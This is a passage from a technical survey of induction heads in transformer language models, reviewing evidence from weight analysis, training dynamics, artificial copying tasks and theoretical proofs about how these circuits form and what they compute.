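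The calculation takes little compute because the factors can be swapped here, which reduces a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix to a 64 by 64 one. Elhage and colleagues scored each head on how far the eigenvalues of its OV matrix lean towards positive values, and did the same for its matching matrix. On a plot of the two scores, all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are positive.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a matrix copies. For a vocabulary of two tokens, consider

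$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 4, as the first column shows. Such matrices are possible because eigenvectors need not be at right angles. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so if they are all positive, tokens must raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe such a matrix as "copying on average".

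An average over the diagonal of the matching matrix does not guarantee reliable matching, which requires each diagonal entry to exceed the others in its row. Elhage and colleagues considered measures closer to this requirement, such as how often a token raises its own probability more than that of any other token. These measures gave consistent results for the heads they examined, but they did not regard any of them as a fully robust definition of copying.

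This evidence may also seem circular, because the paper selected these heads for having more K-composition than chance, then examined the K-composition term and found the expected result. The paper's answer is that a large term need not be positive. Multiplying a head's $W_K$ by $-1$ confirms this, since it leaves the composition score unchanged but flips the sign of every eigenvalue of the matching matrix. The head would then avoid matching tokens, but it would still have been selected.

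This answer still holds despite the error in the library. The faulty score did favour heads whose queries and keys use the same information, which is closer to the property the eigenvalue test was meant to check. But changing the sign of $W_K$ leaves the faulty score unchanged too.

The OV half of the argument is weaker because a positive OV matrix does little to set induction heads apart. By the same statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models were copying heads, although they write that there was no reason to expect all the OV circuits to be positive. The argument depends mostly on the matching matrix, which represents one of the 169 products in a layer-1 head's attention score. Its eigenvalues don't indicate how large the other 168 are.

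### Virtual heads taken together

Composition scores measure one pair of heads at a time. Even if each of the 144 virtual attention heads is negligible, together they could matter. Elhage and colleagues checked this by removing the longer paths from the model and running it on text.

A virtual head exists only as a term in the expanded equation, so it has no activation to set to zero. The method is instead to run the model several times. The first run records every attention pattern, and all later runs reuse those patterns. Each later run also saves every head's output, but adds something else to the residual stream in its place.

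| Run | What each head adds to the stream | Paths that reach the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its normal output | All 169 |
| 2 | Nothing | The direct path only |
| 3 | The output saved in run 2 | The direct path and 24 single-head paths |
| 4 | The output saved in run 3 | All 169 |

In run 2 the heads add nothing to the residual stream, so each head computes its output from the token embeddings alone. Run 3 adds those outputs to the stream, so the model's predictions include the contribution of each individual head but not the paths through two heads, called virtual heads. During run 3 the layer-1 heads also receive the output of layer 0, and run 4 adds what they compute from it to the stream. The drop in loss from run 2 to run 3 is the contribution of the individual heads, and any further drop in run 4 is the contribution of the virtual heads.

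Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads had "a pretty small marginal effect" in this model. They then divided the individual heads by layer and concluded that the layer-1 heads, which include the induction heads, were most worth studying. This procedure measures loss and doesn't use the Frobenius norm, so the library error does not affect it. Its result is now better evidence than the original diagram that V-composition matters little in this model.

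Olsson and colleagues note that, with the attention patterns held fixed, removing a head is the same as subtracting every term that contains it from the logits (up to the rescaling that layer normalisation introduces). But the fixed patterns come from the intact model. In run 3, an induction head's attention to "ley" depends on all 169 products in its score, including any that draw on the head for the last several tokens. The procedure therefore measures how useful a layer-1 head is given its attention pattern, but not what produced that pattern. It also does not distinguish a head's copying from anything else the head does. Elhage and colleagues mention that a variant of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition, the two kinds of composition that the minimal circuit is meant to explain copying with.

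### Large weights and useful weights

The norms and eigenvalues in this analysis describe what the parameters would do to any input, regardless of how often that input occurs. Later research has shown that ignoring frequency can be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer and expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and output logits.

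For the token "IN", the largest direct connection to an output promotes "utions", as if to complete a word. In the training set "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse. It exists because many connections share a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. In some cases the largest connections were helpful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to pieces of Chinese characters. The researchers also ranked connections by their estimated effect on the output probabilities, and found that deleting the bottom 70% increased the loss by only 0.01 nats.

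Accidental interference fully affects the composition score, because a Frobenius norm includes useful and useless weights alike. It probably affects the eigenvalue test less, because there is no obvious reason why interference would favour identical tokens over different ones.

The composition score works poorly in larger models. *Talking Heads* applied it to pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and found that their scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads. Splitting each head's matrix into 64 rank-one components by singular value decomposition, and scoring each component separately, made the signal much clearer. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average in its connection to head 9.9.

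This worked for Q- and V-composition but failed for K-composition, which the researchers tested on a previous-token head and an induction head. One likely reason is that the Q-composition signal they found, roughly whether to avoid the first or the second name in a sentence, fits in a single dimension. Matching arbitrary tokens takes many dimensions, so no single component would stand out.

Composition scores are norms, so they have no sign and cannot show whether one head's influence on another is helpful. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compares composition scores with ablations for every pair of first- and second-layer heads in a small transformer. Three first-layer heads strongly influenced where the second-layer heads attended. Removing the same three heads while holding the attention patterns fixed improved performance. These previous-token heads apparently helped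 through the keys but interfered through the values.

*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one head in GPT-2 Small, shows most clearly that finding a mechanism in the weights is different from measuring how much behaviour it explains. This head does roughly the opposite of an induction head. It attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's probability. The researchers found from the OV circuit that the head suppresses 84.7% of the tokens it attends to, and from the QK circuit that it attends to the predicted token across 95.7% of the vocabulary.

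Neither figure measures the share of the head's effect on real text that these two operations account for. To measure that, the researchers deleted everything else the head does and ran the model on web pages. The two operations alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. Elhage and colleagues had examined the OV and QK circuits of their induction heads in much the same way, but did not reduce the heads to the minimal circuit and measure how much of their effect remained.

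## Evidence from watching the circuit form in training

A trained model's weights show which heads could work together, but not how much the model's predictions depend on them. An untrained model has no induction heads and cannot copy, so researchers can get some evidence of this dependence by saving the model at many points during training and checking whether copying improves when the circuit forms.

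### Two scores to follow during training

Olsson and colleagues trained twelve small models with one to six layers, half of them with MLPs and half without. They trained each model for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a snapshot every 50 steps (about 50 million tokens), giving 200 per model. They also examined six larger models with up to 40 layers, but had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

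They ran every snapshot on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and calculated an in-context learning score:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token of a passage. The score is negative when later tokens are easier to predict. A score of −0.4, or a gain of 0.4 nats from context, means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

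Olsson and colleagues admit that the choice of tokens 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary. By token 50 the language and document type are usually clear, and token 500 is near the end of the passage. Other choices lead to the same conclusions. Early in training, the loss largely stops falling after about token 50, but later in training it keeps falling past that point.

The score covers more than copying, and it is only a difference: the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. If the loss on the 50th token fell from 4.0 to 3.5 nats and the loss on the 500th fell from 3.6 to 3.1, the score would stay at −0.4, although the model had improved considerably at both positions.

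The prefix-matching score is the average share of a single head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should attend to, which is the one that followed an earlier copy of the current token. To measure it, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times and put a start marker in front.

They also tracked a measure computed from the weights, the sum of the eigenvalues of a head's matching matrix, with each earlier head weighted by how much it attends to the previous token. In the small attention-only models, this measure correlates well with the prefix-matching score. Most heads that pass the behavioural test therefore have the K-composition term of the minimal circuit in their weights, although the correlation does not rule out contributions from other terms.

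### The phase change

In models with more than one layer, the gain from context rises abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stays constant for the rest of training. Induction heads appear in the same window. The loss curve has a small bump there, where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after, and this is the only part of training where the curve is not convex. Since the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, a visible bump means that a large share of the model's predictions changed.

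Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change and compare it to ice melting. It does not occur in their one-layer models, where induction heads never form, little in-context learning develops, and the loss curve has no bump.

They estimate that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in this window. For a final gain of 0.4 nats, the gain before the window must therefore be below 0.1 nats, since a rise from 0.15 to 0.4 would be only about 62% of the total.

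To see what kind of predictions changed, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" recorded each snapshot's loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage, and used principal component analysis to reduce each list of losses to two dimensions. Each model then traces a path as it trains. The paths of all the models with more than one layer turn sharply during the phase change.

In the opening of *Harry Potter*, most of the tokens whose probability changed belong to sequences that occur several times. The model becomes much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" when the name has appeared earlier. It becomes worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" and the model now predicts it again.

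The mistake is better evidence than the success because almost any improvement in using context could help with a repeated name, but few would make a new name harder to predict. A crude copying head could also promote "Dursley" after "Mrs", but one-layer models have such heads and never go through a phase change. Olsson and colleagues describe the passage as anecdotal. They also ran a more systematic check by removing heads from the trained models one at a time. Removing an induction head shifts the losses on the 10,000 tokens back towards their values before the phase change.

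### When it happens, and whether the training schedule causes it

The paper by Olsson and colleagues gives two different ranges for when the phase change occurs. The main text puts it at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the details of the small models in the PDF put it at "1-3 billion". These ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion. The web version of the small-model details says "approximately 13 billion tokens", which is impossible because those models trained on only about 10 billion. It is evidently missing the dash in "1-3".

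The difference matters because the training schedule changed twice. The learning rate increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was reduced after about 5 billion. If the phase change runs from 1 to 3 billion tokens, it starts while the learning rate is still rising. If it runs from 2.5 to 5 billion, it ends just as weight decay is reduced. Olsson and colleagues conclude that neither schedule change causes the phase change.

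The learning rate schedule probably does not explain the jump. If the one-layer models followed the same schedule, as the description of the small models implies, a rising learning rate is not enough to produce the jump, because those models did not show it. The research group Timaeus later trained a model at a constant learning rate, and it also acquired induction heads and in-context learning together.

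The agreement between Anthropic's models is weaker evidence than one would expect from so many models. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so a feature of the data could have set the timing of the phase change for all of them. But some of the small models were trained on a second dataset, of books only, and these went through the phase change in the same way.

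For the large models, the timing is also imprecise. Their snapshots come at doubling intervals, so for most of them one snapshot is at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion. Two changes between snapshots can appear simultaneous even if one came long before the other. The small models do not have this problem because they have dozens of snapshots within the window.

### Moving the phase change

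One-layer and deeper models differ in many ways besides induction heads, so comparing them provides only weak evidence on its own. Olsson and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the architecture to make induction easier and checking whether in-context learning changed too.

They used the smeared-key models introduced earlier, in which each head $h$ has a trainable number $\alpha^h$ that mixes each key $k_j$ with the preceding one to give $k'_j$. A query at position $i$ then gives position $j$ the score

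$$q_i\cdot k'_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\; q_i\cdot k_j \;+\; \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\; q_i\cdot k_{j-1}.$$

The second term lets a head that matches identical tokens perform induction without help from another layer.

Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If induction heads are one of several large contributors, they expected part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time. They trained one- and two-layer models with smeared keys, along with ordinary models for comparison. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, and the two-layer model did so earlier than its ordinary counterpart. They also mention an earlier change in larger models, but they present smeared-key models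 with only one or two layers.

A one-layer model with smeared keys still goes through the phase change, even though it has no later layer to pass information to. This is the strongest of the training results because it rules out the possibility, which timing alone leaves open, that the phase change happens when a model learns to pass information from one layer to the next, with induction heads as one of many results.

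The experiment supports the induction rule more than the two-head circuit. The one-layer model has no previous-token head, so its result shows that keys which depend on the preceding token are enough. Smeared keys also let any head attend to a token because of what came before it, which could help predict common phrases as well as repeated ones. The early jump in a modified two-layer model does not show that an ordinary one relies on induction heads to the same extent.

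### The stages of the Timaeus model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues followed the same process in a smaller model. This Timaeus model has 3.36 million parameters, with two attention layers of eight heads each, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. As in Anthropic's small models, the way it handles position rules out pointer arithmetic.

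Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages without using any measure of copying. They estimated the local learning coefficient, which roughly counts the parameters that affect the loss near their current values. In the simplest case, the coefficient is half the number of parameters that affect the loss. A stage ends where the estimate levels off. They looked for changes in the heads and in the model's predictions only after they had identified the stages.

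| Stage | Steps | Tokens (billions) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0–0.09 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | Multigrams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.1 | Convergence |

The token counts are based on 100 passages of 1,024 tokens per step. Multigrams are common sequences of tokens, usually three or four in this research, and other tokens may come between them.

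At the end of LM1, the model's predictions are within 0.3 nats of the best that bigram statistics allow. In LM2 it becomes much better at finishing common sequences of three and four tokens. Over LM3 and LM4, previous-token scores rise in the two layer-0 heads that end up in the induction circuit. In LM4 the prefix-matching scores of two layer-1 heads rise and the in-context learning score improves. On the *Harry Potter* paragraph, Hoogland and colleagues found that the model predicts tokens within later appearances of "Dursley" better after LM4 than before LM3, as in Anthropic's models.

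LM4 overlaps with the range of 1 to 3 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues give for their small models. It comes at a much later step, though, because each step in the Timaeus run used about a tenth as many tokens.

The stage boundaries depend on how much Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve and on what they count as level. In theory, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has not reached. They did find LM1 to LM4 again in each of five runs with different starting weights and data orders, but they do not claim that other architectures or datasets would produce the same stages.

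Their appendix also misdescribes the prefix-matching score as attention from the second A to the first A, which is what a duplicate-token head does. Olsson and colleagues introduced a similar error when they revised their definition in September 2022. In the revised definition, the head attends to tokens that came before earlier copies of the current token, although the next sentence still correctly refers to the token that should come next. Both errors are probably slips in wording. In the Timaeus model, the two high-scoring heads also have strong K-composition with the previous-token heads, which a duplicate-token head would not need.

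### Why the parts form in sequence

A previous-token head attends by position, so it cannot form until the model uses position information. According to Hoogland and colleagues, removing the position embeddings barely changes the loss until the end of LM1. During LM2, the embeddings start to affect the loss, and some layer-0 heads begin to attend more to the previous token.

The connection between the layers also starts to form early. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, report that K-composition between the future previous-token and induction heads rises gradually from about step 2,000, with a sudden change in slope near step 8,500. The prefix-matching and in-context learning scores change mostly after that. The behaviour therefore appears much more suddenly than the weights behind it develop. Similarly abrupt changes occur in simple artificial tasks, where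 researchers can study the causes more closely.

Previous-token heads form before there is an induction head to use them, probably because they are useful on their own. At "urs", a previous-token head can supply the information that "D" came just before, which helps to predict "ley" if "Dursley" is common in the training data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, found that at step 8,500 the heads that later became previous-token heads and induction heads were helping to predict simple multigrams. The circuit apparently formed from heads that already had another use.

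In-context learning jumps in LM4, when the induction heads form, and not in LM3, when the previous-token heads form. This is expected if copying needs both kinds of head, and it counts against the explanation that the benefit comes simply from knowing the previous token. The evidence is less clean than it looks in the table, because the previous-token heads continue to strengthen during LM4. LM4 is also not a single event, since the two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, develop at different times.

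The rising K-composition between the previous-token heads and the induction heads links the two. Their order of formation alone would not show that the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, since unrelated parts of a model can also form one after the other. Some connections outside the minimal circuit weaken at the same time. Wang and colleagues report that the induction heads' K-composition with the layer-0 multigram heads begins to fall during LM4. This suggests that the induction heads move closer to the minimal circuit as they form, though composition scores cannot show whether the remaining connections help or interfere.

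*Embryology of a Language Model* adds a different kind of measurement, called a susceptibility. Wang and colleagues make many small changes to one head's weights and check whether the changes that hurt the model overall also hurt its prediction of a particular token. If they do, the head probably helps with that prediction. For repeated pairs of tokens that are not common bigrams, the average susceptibilities start to change slowly at about step 2,000, then begin changing rapidly shortly before step 10,000. The overall pattern of development was very similar in four training runs.

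A third layer-0 head, head 0.5, also has a pattern of susceptibilities like that of the two previous-token heads, although it attends mainly to the current token. The same grouping appears in all four runs. Wang and colleagues count head 0.5 as part of the induction circuit, but the minimal circuit does not include such a head. The grouping does not prove that the induction heads read head 0.5's output, but it is a reason to doubt that the previous-token heads and induction heads are the only ones involved.

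### What else changes in the same window

Olsson and colleagues think it very unlikely that two sharp changes would coincide in so many models without some causal connection. But they warn that a third change could cause both. If models learn at this point to combine heads across layers, other combinations could appear alongside induction heads and account for part of the gain. They are particularly concerned about this in large models, which have more heads to combine.

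Wang and colleagues found that in the small Timaeus model, multigram heads in the two layers start to work together around the end of LM3 and during LM4, for example to match nested brackets. *Embryology of a Language Model* describes another structure, which distinguishes spaces by how many other spaces come before them. It starts to develop at about step 1,000 and is still changing at the end of LM4. Wang and colleagues do not yet know how it works, but they suspect that it involves many heads.

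Neither of these is an obvious way to copy an arbitrary sequence, so they cast more doubt on induction heads as the source of all the new in-context learning than as the source of the new copying. Closing a bracket or continuing a long run of spaces requires information from earlier in the text, so improvements of this kind could affect the in-context learning score without any copying.

A bump in the loss curve is also not enough evidence on its own that induction heads have formed. Hoogland and colleagues found a noticeable bump early in the training of a one-layer model, around the time it finished learning bigrams, and one-layer models of this kind do not form induction heads.

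The mechanism behind in-context learning is even less certain after the phase change. Olsson and colleagues point out that it could change even if the in-context learning score stays constant. The model continues to improve at token 50, and gaining 0.4 nats from a lower loss is probably harder, so other mechanisms may contribute more as training goes on. They are more confident that induction heads account for most in-context learning at the transition than at the end of training. The Timaeus results do little to settle this. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes in LM5, which takes up two thirds of training, but they say their measures could have missed some.

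The 75% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the induction heads' share, and Olsson and colleagues call that reading naive. The true share is smaller if other structures that formed in the same window contribute to the score. It could also be larger, since induction heads may have taken over predictions that cruder copying heads made earlier in training. Some of the gain from before the phase change would then depend on induction heads by the end of training.

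## Evidence from artificial tasks and proofs

Copying is only one of many ways to predict ordinary text, which makes it hard to tell which parts of a language model do the copying. Researchers can avoid this by training a small transformer on a task that requires only copying. If the previous-token head and the induction head fully explain copying, they should account for everything such a model does. They do in the smallest models, which have one head per layer, but less well in models with more heads than the task needs.

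### One head in each layer

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained a model with two attention-only layers and one head in each. Every sequence lists eight items, each followed by its label, and ends by repeating one of the items. The model has to give that item's label. The pairs are new in every sequence, so memorising them would not help.

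Muşat and colleagues rewrote the trained weights in terms of token and position embeddings, which shows directly how strongly each token or position attends to every other. In each layer, the rewritten weights had one strong diagonal and little else besides noise. In layer 0, every position attends to the one before it. In layer 1, the repeated item attends to the label that followed its first appearance, and the output layer promotes that label. The model learned this minimal circuit even though it adds position embeddings to its residual stream and so could in principle have learned pointer arithmetic instead.

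The setup favoured such a clean result. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions for only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so every embedding can have its own direction. In Anthropic's models, by contrast, 50,000 tokens share 768 dimensions.

To explain why training leads to these weights, Muşat and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each head writes to its own part of the residual stream, and items, labels and positions are random vectors with $D$ entries. The model has $28D^2$ weights, or 7,168 when $D$ is 16, but they proved that training can change only 19 independent combinations of them. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the data leaves their distribution unchanged. Rotations then cannot change the average gradient either. Few matrices have this property, mainly multiples of the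 identity, so each block of weights reduces to one or two numbers.

Only three of the 19 numbers become large in training, one each for attending to the previous position, matching and output. When Muşat and colleagues trained the model with only these three free to change, it learned the task slightly faster. These three are therefore enough, but finding out whether a normally trained model uses the other 16 would require deleting them after training.

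### Models with MLP layers

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on Markov chains with ten states. When trained on enough different chains, the models learn to estimate, from the sequence so far, how often each state follows the current one. They do this with a statistical induction head, which averages over all earlier matches.

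Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit by treating the model's layers as nodes in a graph, with separate connections into the queries, keys and values of each attention layer. For each connection in turn, they replaced the vector passing along it with its average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The first attention layer attended to the previous state and the second to the states that followed earlier matches, as expected. But the second attention layer's queries, keys and values came mainly through the first MLP layer, which an induction head does not need. The model therefore follows the induction rule, but not through the minimal circuit's direct connection between heads.

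A reduced, attention-only version of the model is closer to the minimal circuit. With one head per layer, the query and the key can each come from the embedding or from the layer-0 head, so the layer-1 attention score is a sum of only four products, compared with 169 in Anthropic's model. Gibson and colleagues found that the K-composition product grew during training while the other three stayed at zero.

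Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, replaced tokens with random vectors, so that a model cannot rely on exact matches. The context is a list of independent Gaussian vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$. The final vector, or query, is a noisy version of one of them, $e_{t_0}$, and the model has to predict a transformed version of the next one:

$$e_{\text{query}} = C\,e_{t_0} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{target} = W\,e_{t_0+1} + \text{noise}.$$

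In one standard setting, each entry of the query has a correlation of about 0.69 with the matching entry of $e_{t_0}$. The position $t_0$ is random, and only this correlation distinguishes $e_{t_0}$ from the other vectors.

The loss stays level at first, then drops sharply and levels off again. In a two-layer model with eight context vectors, the previous-token and induction scores were negligible at step 120 and high by step 200, after the loss had dropped. Gonon and colleagues found the same pattern in every model that solved the task, with up to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. One-layer models never solved it. The mechanism also worked on non-Gaussian data. When the researchers froze a trained model and replaced only its input and output embeddings, it learned to classify images of handwritten characters with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch.

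These models also have MLP layers, and the reported scores come from the best head in each model. The scores show that both kinds of head are present when a model succeeds, but not how much its success depends on them.

Gonon and colleagues proved their result about training for a much simpler attention-only model. They removed the noise, fixed a perfect previous-token head and the correct values in advance, and trained only the induction head's matching matrix. Softmax never gives all the attention to one position while the scores are finite, so on typical data this matrix must keep growing for the loss to approach zero. They proved that if gradient descent brings the loss to zero, and some further technical conditions hold, the matrix converges to the direction that, for a given matrix size, maximizes the gap between the scores of the true match and its closest competitor. The matrix's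 size grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and attention increasingly concentrates on the match. They did not prove that training will succeed or that a previous-token head will form.

### How long the circuit takes to form

Muşat and colleagues also proved how the learning time depends on $N$, the number of item-label pairs. Their proof assumes that only the three important weights change, that all the input vectors are orthogonal, and that the query is always about the last pair. The output weight then passes a threshold first, after a time proportional to $N$. The matching weight and then the previous-token weight follow, both after times proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the circuit take about four times as long to form.

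The untrained heads spread their attention evenly, so the model first improves by outputting an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up about $1/(2N)$ of that average, which gives the output weight a gradient proportional to $1/N$. The label's position also contains a trace of the preceding item, because the untrained layer-0 head averages over all earlier tokens. That trace is also proportional to $1/N$, so the gradient for matching is proportional to $1/N^2$. Once matching and output both work, the gradient for attending to the previous token is strong.

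The order was the reverse in the Timaeus language model, where the previous-token heads began to form before the induction heads. The difference probably comes from the data. Random labels make the previous token useless on its own, whereas in text it helps to predict common phrases. An experiment by Gibson and colleagues supports this explanation. Their Markov chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the state before the current one, so attending to that state directly helps the model predict the next one. When they removed this tendency by resampling the second-to-last state, attention to the previous state grew much more slowly at first.

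Their theory also gives a different learning time, proportional to $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$ when the model is trained only on the final prediction. One likely reason for the difference is that each of the ten states recurs many times in a long sequence, while each item in the other task appears only once before the query. Learning times from either task are therefore a poor guide to when a language model will form induction heads.

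### When a model has heads to spare

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the images. There are five possible labels, assigned at random in each sequence. The model first learns to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rises abruptly to 99.99%.

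All eight layer-1 heads became induction heads to some degree. Accuracy was 98% with only the strongest head active in that layer, and about 98% with only that head removed. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with just one active layer-1 head, it still learned the task, but more slowly.

Layer 0 has three previous-token heads, and their connections to the induction heads overlap. The best single pair reached 90% accuracy with all the other heads' direct contributions removed, but only while the induction head received the same value vectors as in the intact model. Those value vectors depend on more than the token embeddings. Singh and colleagues separated the two influences by removing layer-0 heads while keeping either the attention patterns or the values of layer 1 unchanged:

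| Layer-0 heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns kept | Accuracy with values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads affect where the induction heads attend, as the minimal circuit predicts. The other five affect what the induction heads copy, through V-composition, which the minimal circuit does not include. Removing heads can also disrupt later computation that depends on their output, so 34% may overstate the importance of these five. Still, the minimal circuit is only part of the mechanism in this model, even though the model's only task is copying.

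A head that attends to the current token could contribute by supplying a second copy of the label. Head 0.5 in the Timaeus model also attends mainly to the current token and may do something similar.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues also investigated why their model's accuracy rises so abruptly. Their method, called clamping, replaces some of the model's activations with ideal values throughout training, so the model only has to learn the rest. In one experiment, an induction head always attends to the correct label, leaving the model to learn only how to copy it. They fixed activations because fixing weights gave unreliable results. A layer taken from another trained model may write the right information into directions that the new model does not use.

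A small example shows how an abrupt change can come from parts that would each improve smoothly. Suppose a model's output is the product of three numbers, $abc$, which should equal 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc .$$

When $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all near zero, their pairwise products are tiny and all three barely move, so the loss stays level for a long time and then falls quickly. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, $a$ changes at rate $1-a$ and approaches its target smoothly from the start.

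Singh and colleagues looked for parts of the induction circuit that behave like $a$, $b$ and $c$. Clamping one layer-0 head's attention to the previous token changed little. When they also clamped the layer's output, the abrupt change shortened from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When they clamped the whole matching operation, the model learned to copy smoothly, without a plateau. When they clamped copying instead, a short plateau remained, and it mostly disappeared when they clamped layer 0 too. They concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching of queries to keys, and its copying of the label.

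The three-part account also explains why the abrupt change comes later when the data has more kinds of image, which slow down matching, or more labels, which slow down copying. In text, every token in the vocabulary is a possible label, so copying may be a larger obstacle than researchers have assumed. The three parts can be hard to tell apart in snapshots saved during ordinary training, because they develop together. When Singh and colleagues gave each of these snapshots a perfect attention pattern, copying also seemed to improve abruptly.

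### What a single layer cannot compute

One-layer models failed in these experiments, but an experiment cannot rule out that some other one-layer model would succeed. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size such a model would need. The task is to output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision does this correctly for every sequence of length $n$, then

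$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

so its size has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. This holds even with an alphabet of three symbols. Two layers can do the same with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as $\log n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice does not know which. If only Alice can send a message, it must contain at least $k$ bits. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits occupy every second place. Bob fills the places in between with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and adds another question mark at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

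$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;?\;\mathbf{0}\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;?$$

A model that solves the induction task outputs 0 here, which is Bob's answer. Each head needs a weighted average over all positions. The key and value at each position depend only on the token there and its place in the sequence, so Alice can compute her share of the average without knowing Bob's choice. She sends Bob that share and its total weight, which takes about $mp$ bits per head, and he adds his own. The whole message takes about $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ must be at least roughly $k$, half the sequence length.

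The theorem allows the one-layer model's queries, keys and values to be any functions of token and position, and allows any function to turn the result into an output. An attention-only model has only linear maps in these places. The bound is also weak at ordinary sizes. For a sequence of 511 tokens, Alice has to send 255 bits, while twelve heads with 64 dimensions each, at 16 bits per number, can carry more than 12,000. The theorem therefore does not explain why Anthropic's one-layer models lacked induction heads. A better explanation is the informal argument that a single layer's keys contain no information about the preceding token.

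### Two layers, or one layer with shifted keys

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, construct a two-layer model without MLPs that comes as close as one likes to the induction rule. They define the rule as an average over all earlier tokens $x_s$, weighted by how well the token before each one matches the current token $x_L$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} x_s\, \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(x_L^\top W x_{s-1}\right).$$

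Each layer needs one head. The layer-0 head ignores token content, and its attention scores fall by $p$ with each step back. In a long sequence, the previous token receives $1-e^{-p}$ of the attention, or 99.3% when $p$ is 5. The residual stream is twice as wide as a token vector, so it can hold the current and previous tokens side by side. The layer-1 head ignores position and does the same matching and copying as in the minimal circuit. The error is at most a constant times $e^{-p}$, regardless of sequence length.

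A single layer can do the same if its keys are shifted, as in the smeared-key models. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, each head can mix both its keys and its values with those of the preceding position. If the keys are fully shifted and the values are unshifted, one head follows the induction rule exactly, with a residual stream half as wide as in the two-layer construction.

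The lower bound does not apply to such a head because the head breaks the assumption that lets Alice compute her share alone. At each of her positions, the attention weight now depends on Bob's symbol and the value depends on her bit, so she cannot add up her values without knowing where Bob put the question mark. Shifting the values would break the same assumption but would not produce induction, because a head that attended to the earlier "urs" would receive the token before it, "D", instead of the one after it, "ley".

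The researchers tested shifted attention in models with MLP layers, using random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. A standard one-layer model had great difficulty with the task, but one with shifted attention learned it perfectly, and faster than a standard two-layer model.

### From copying tasks to text

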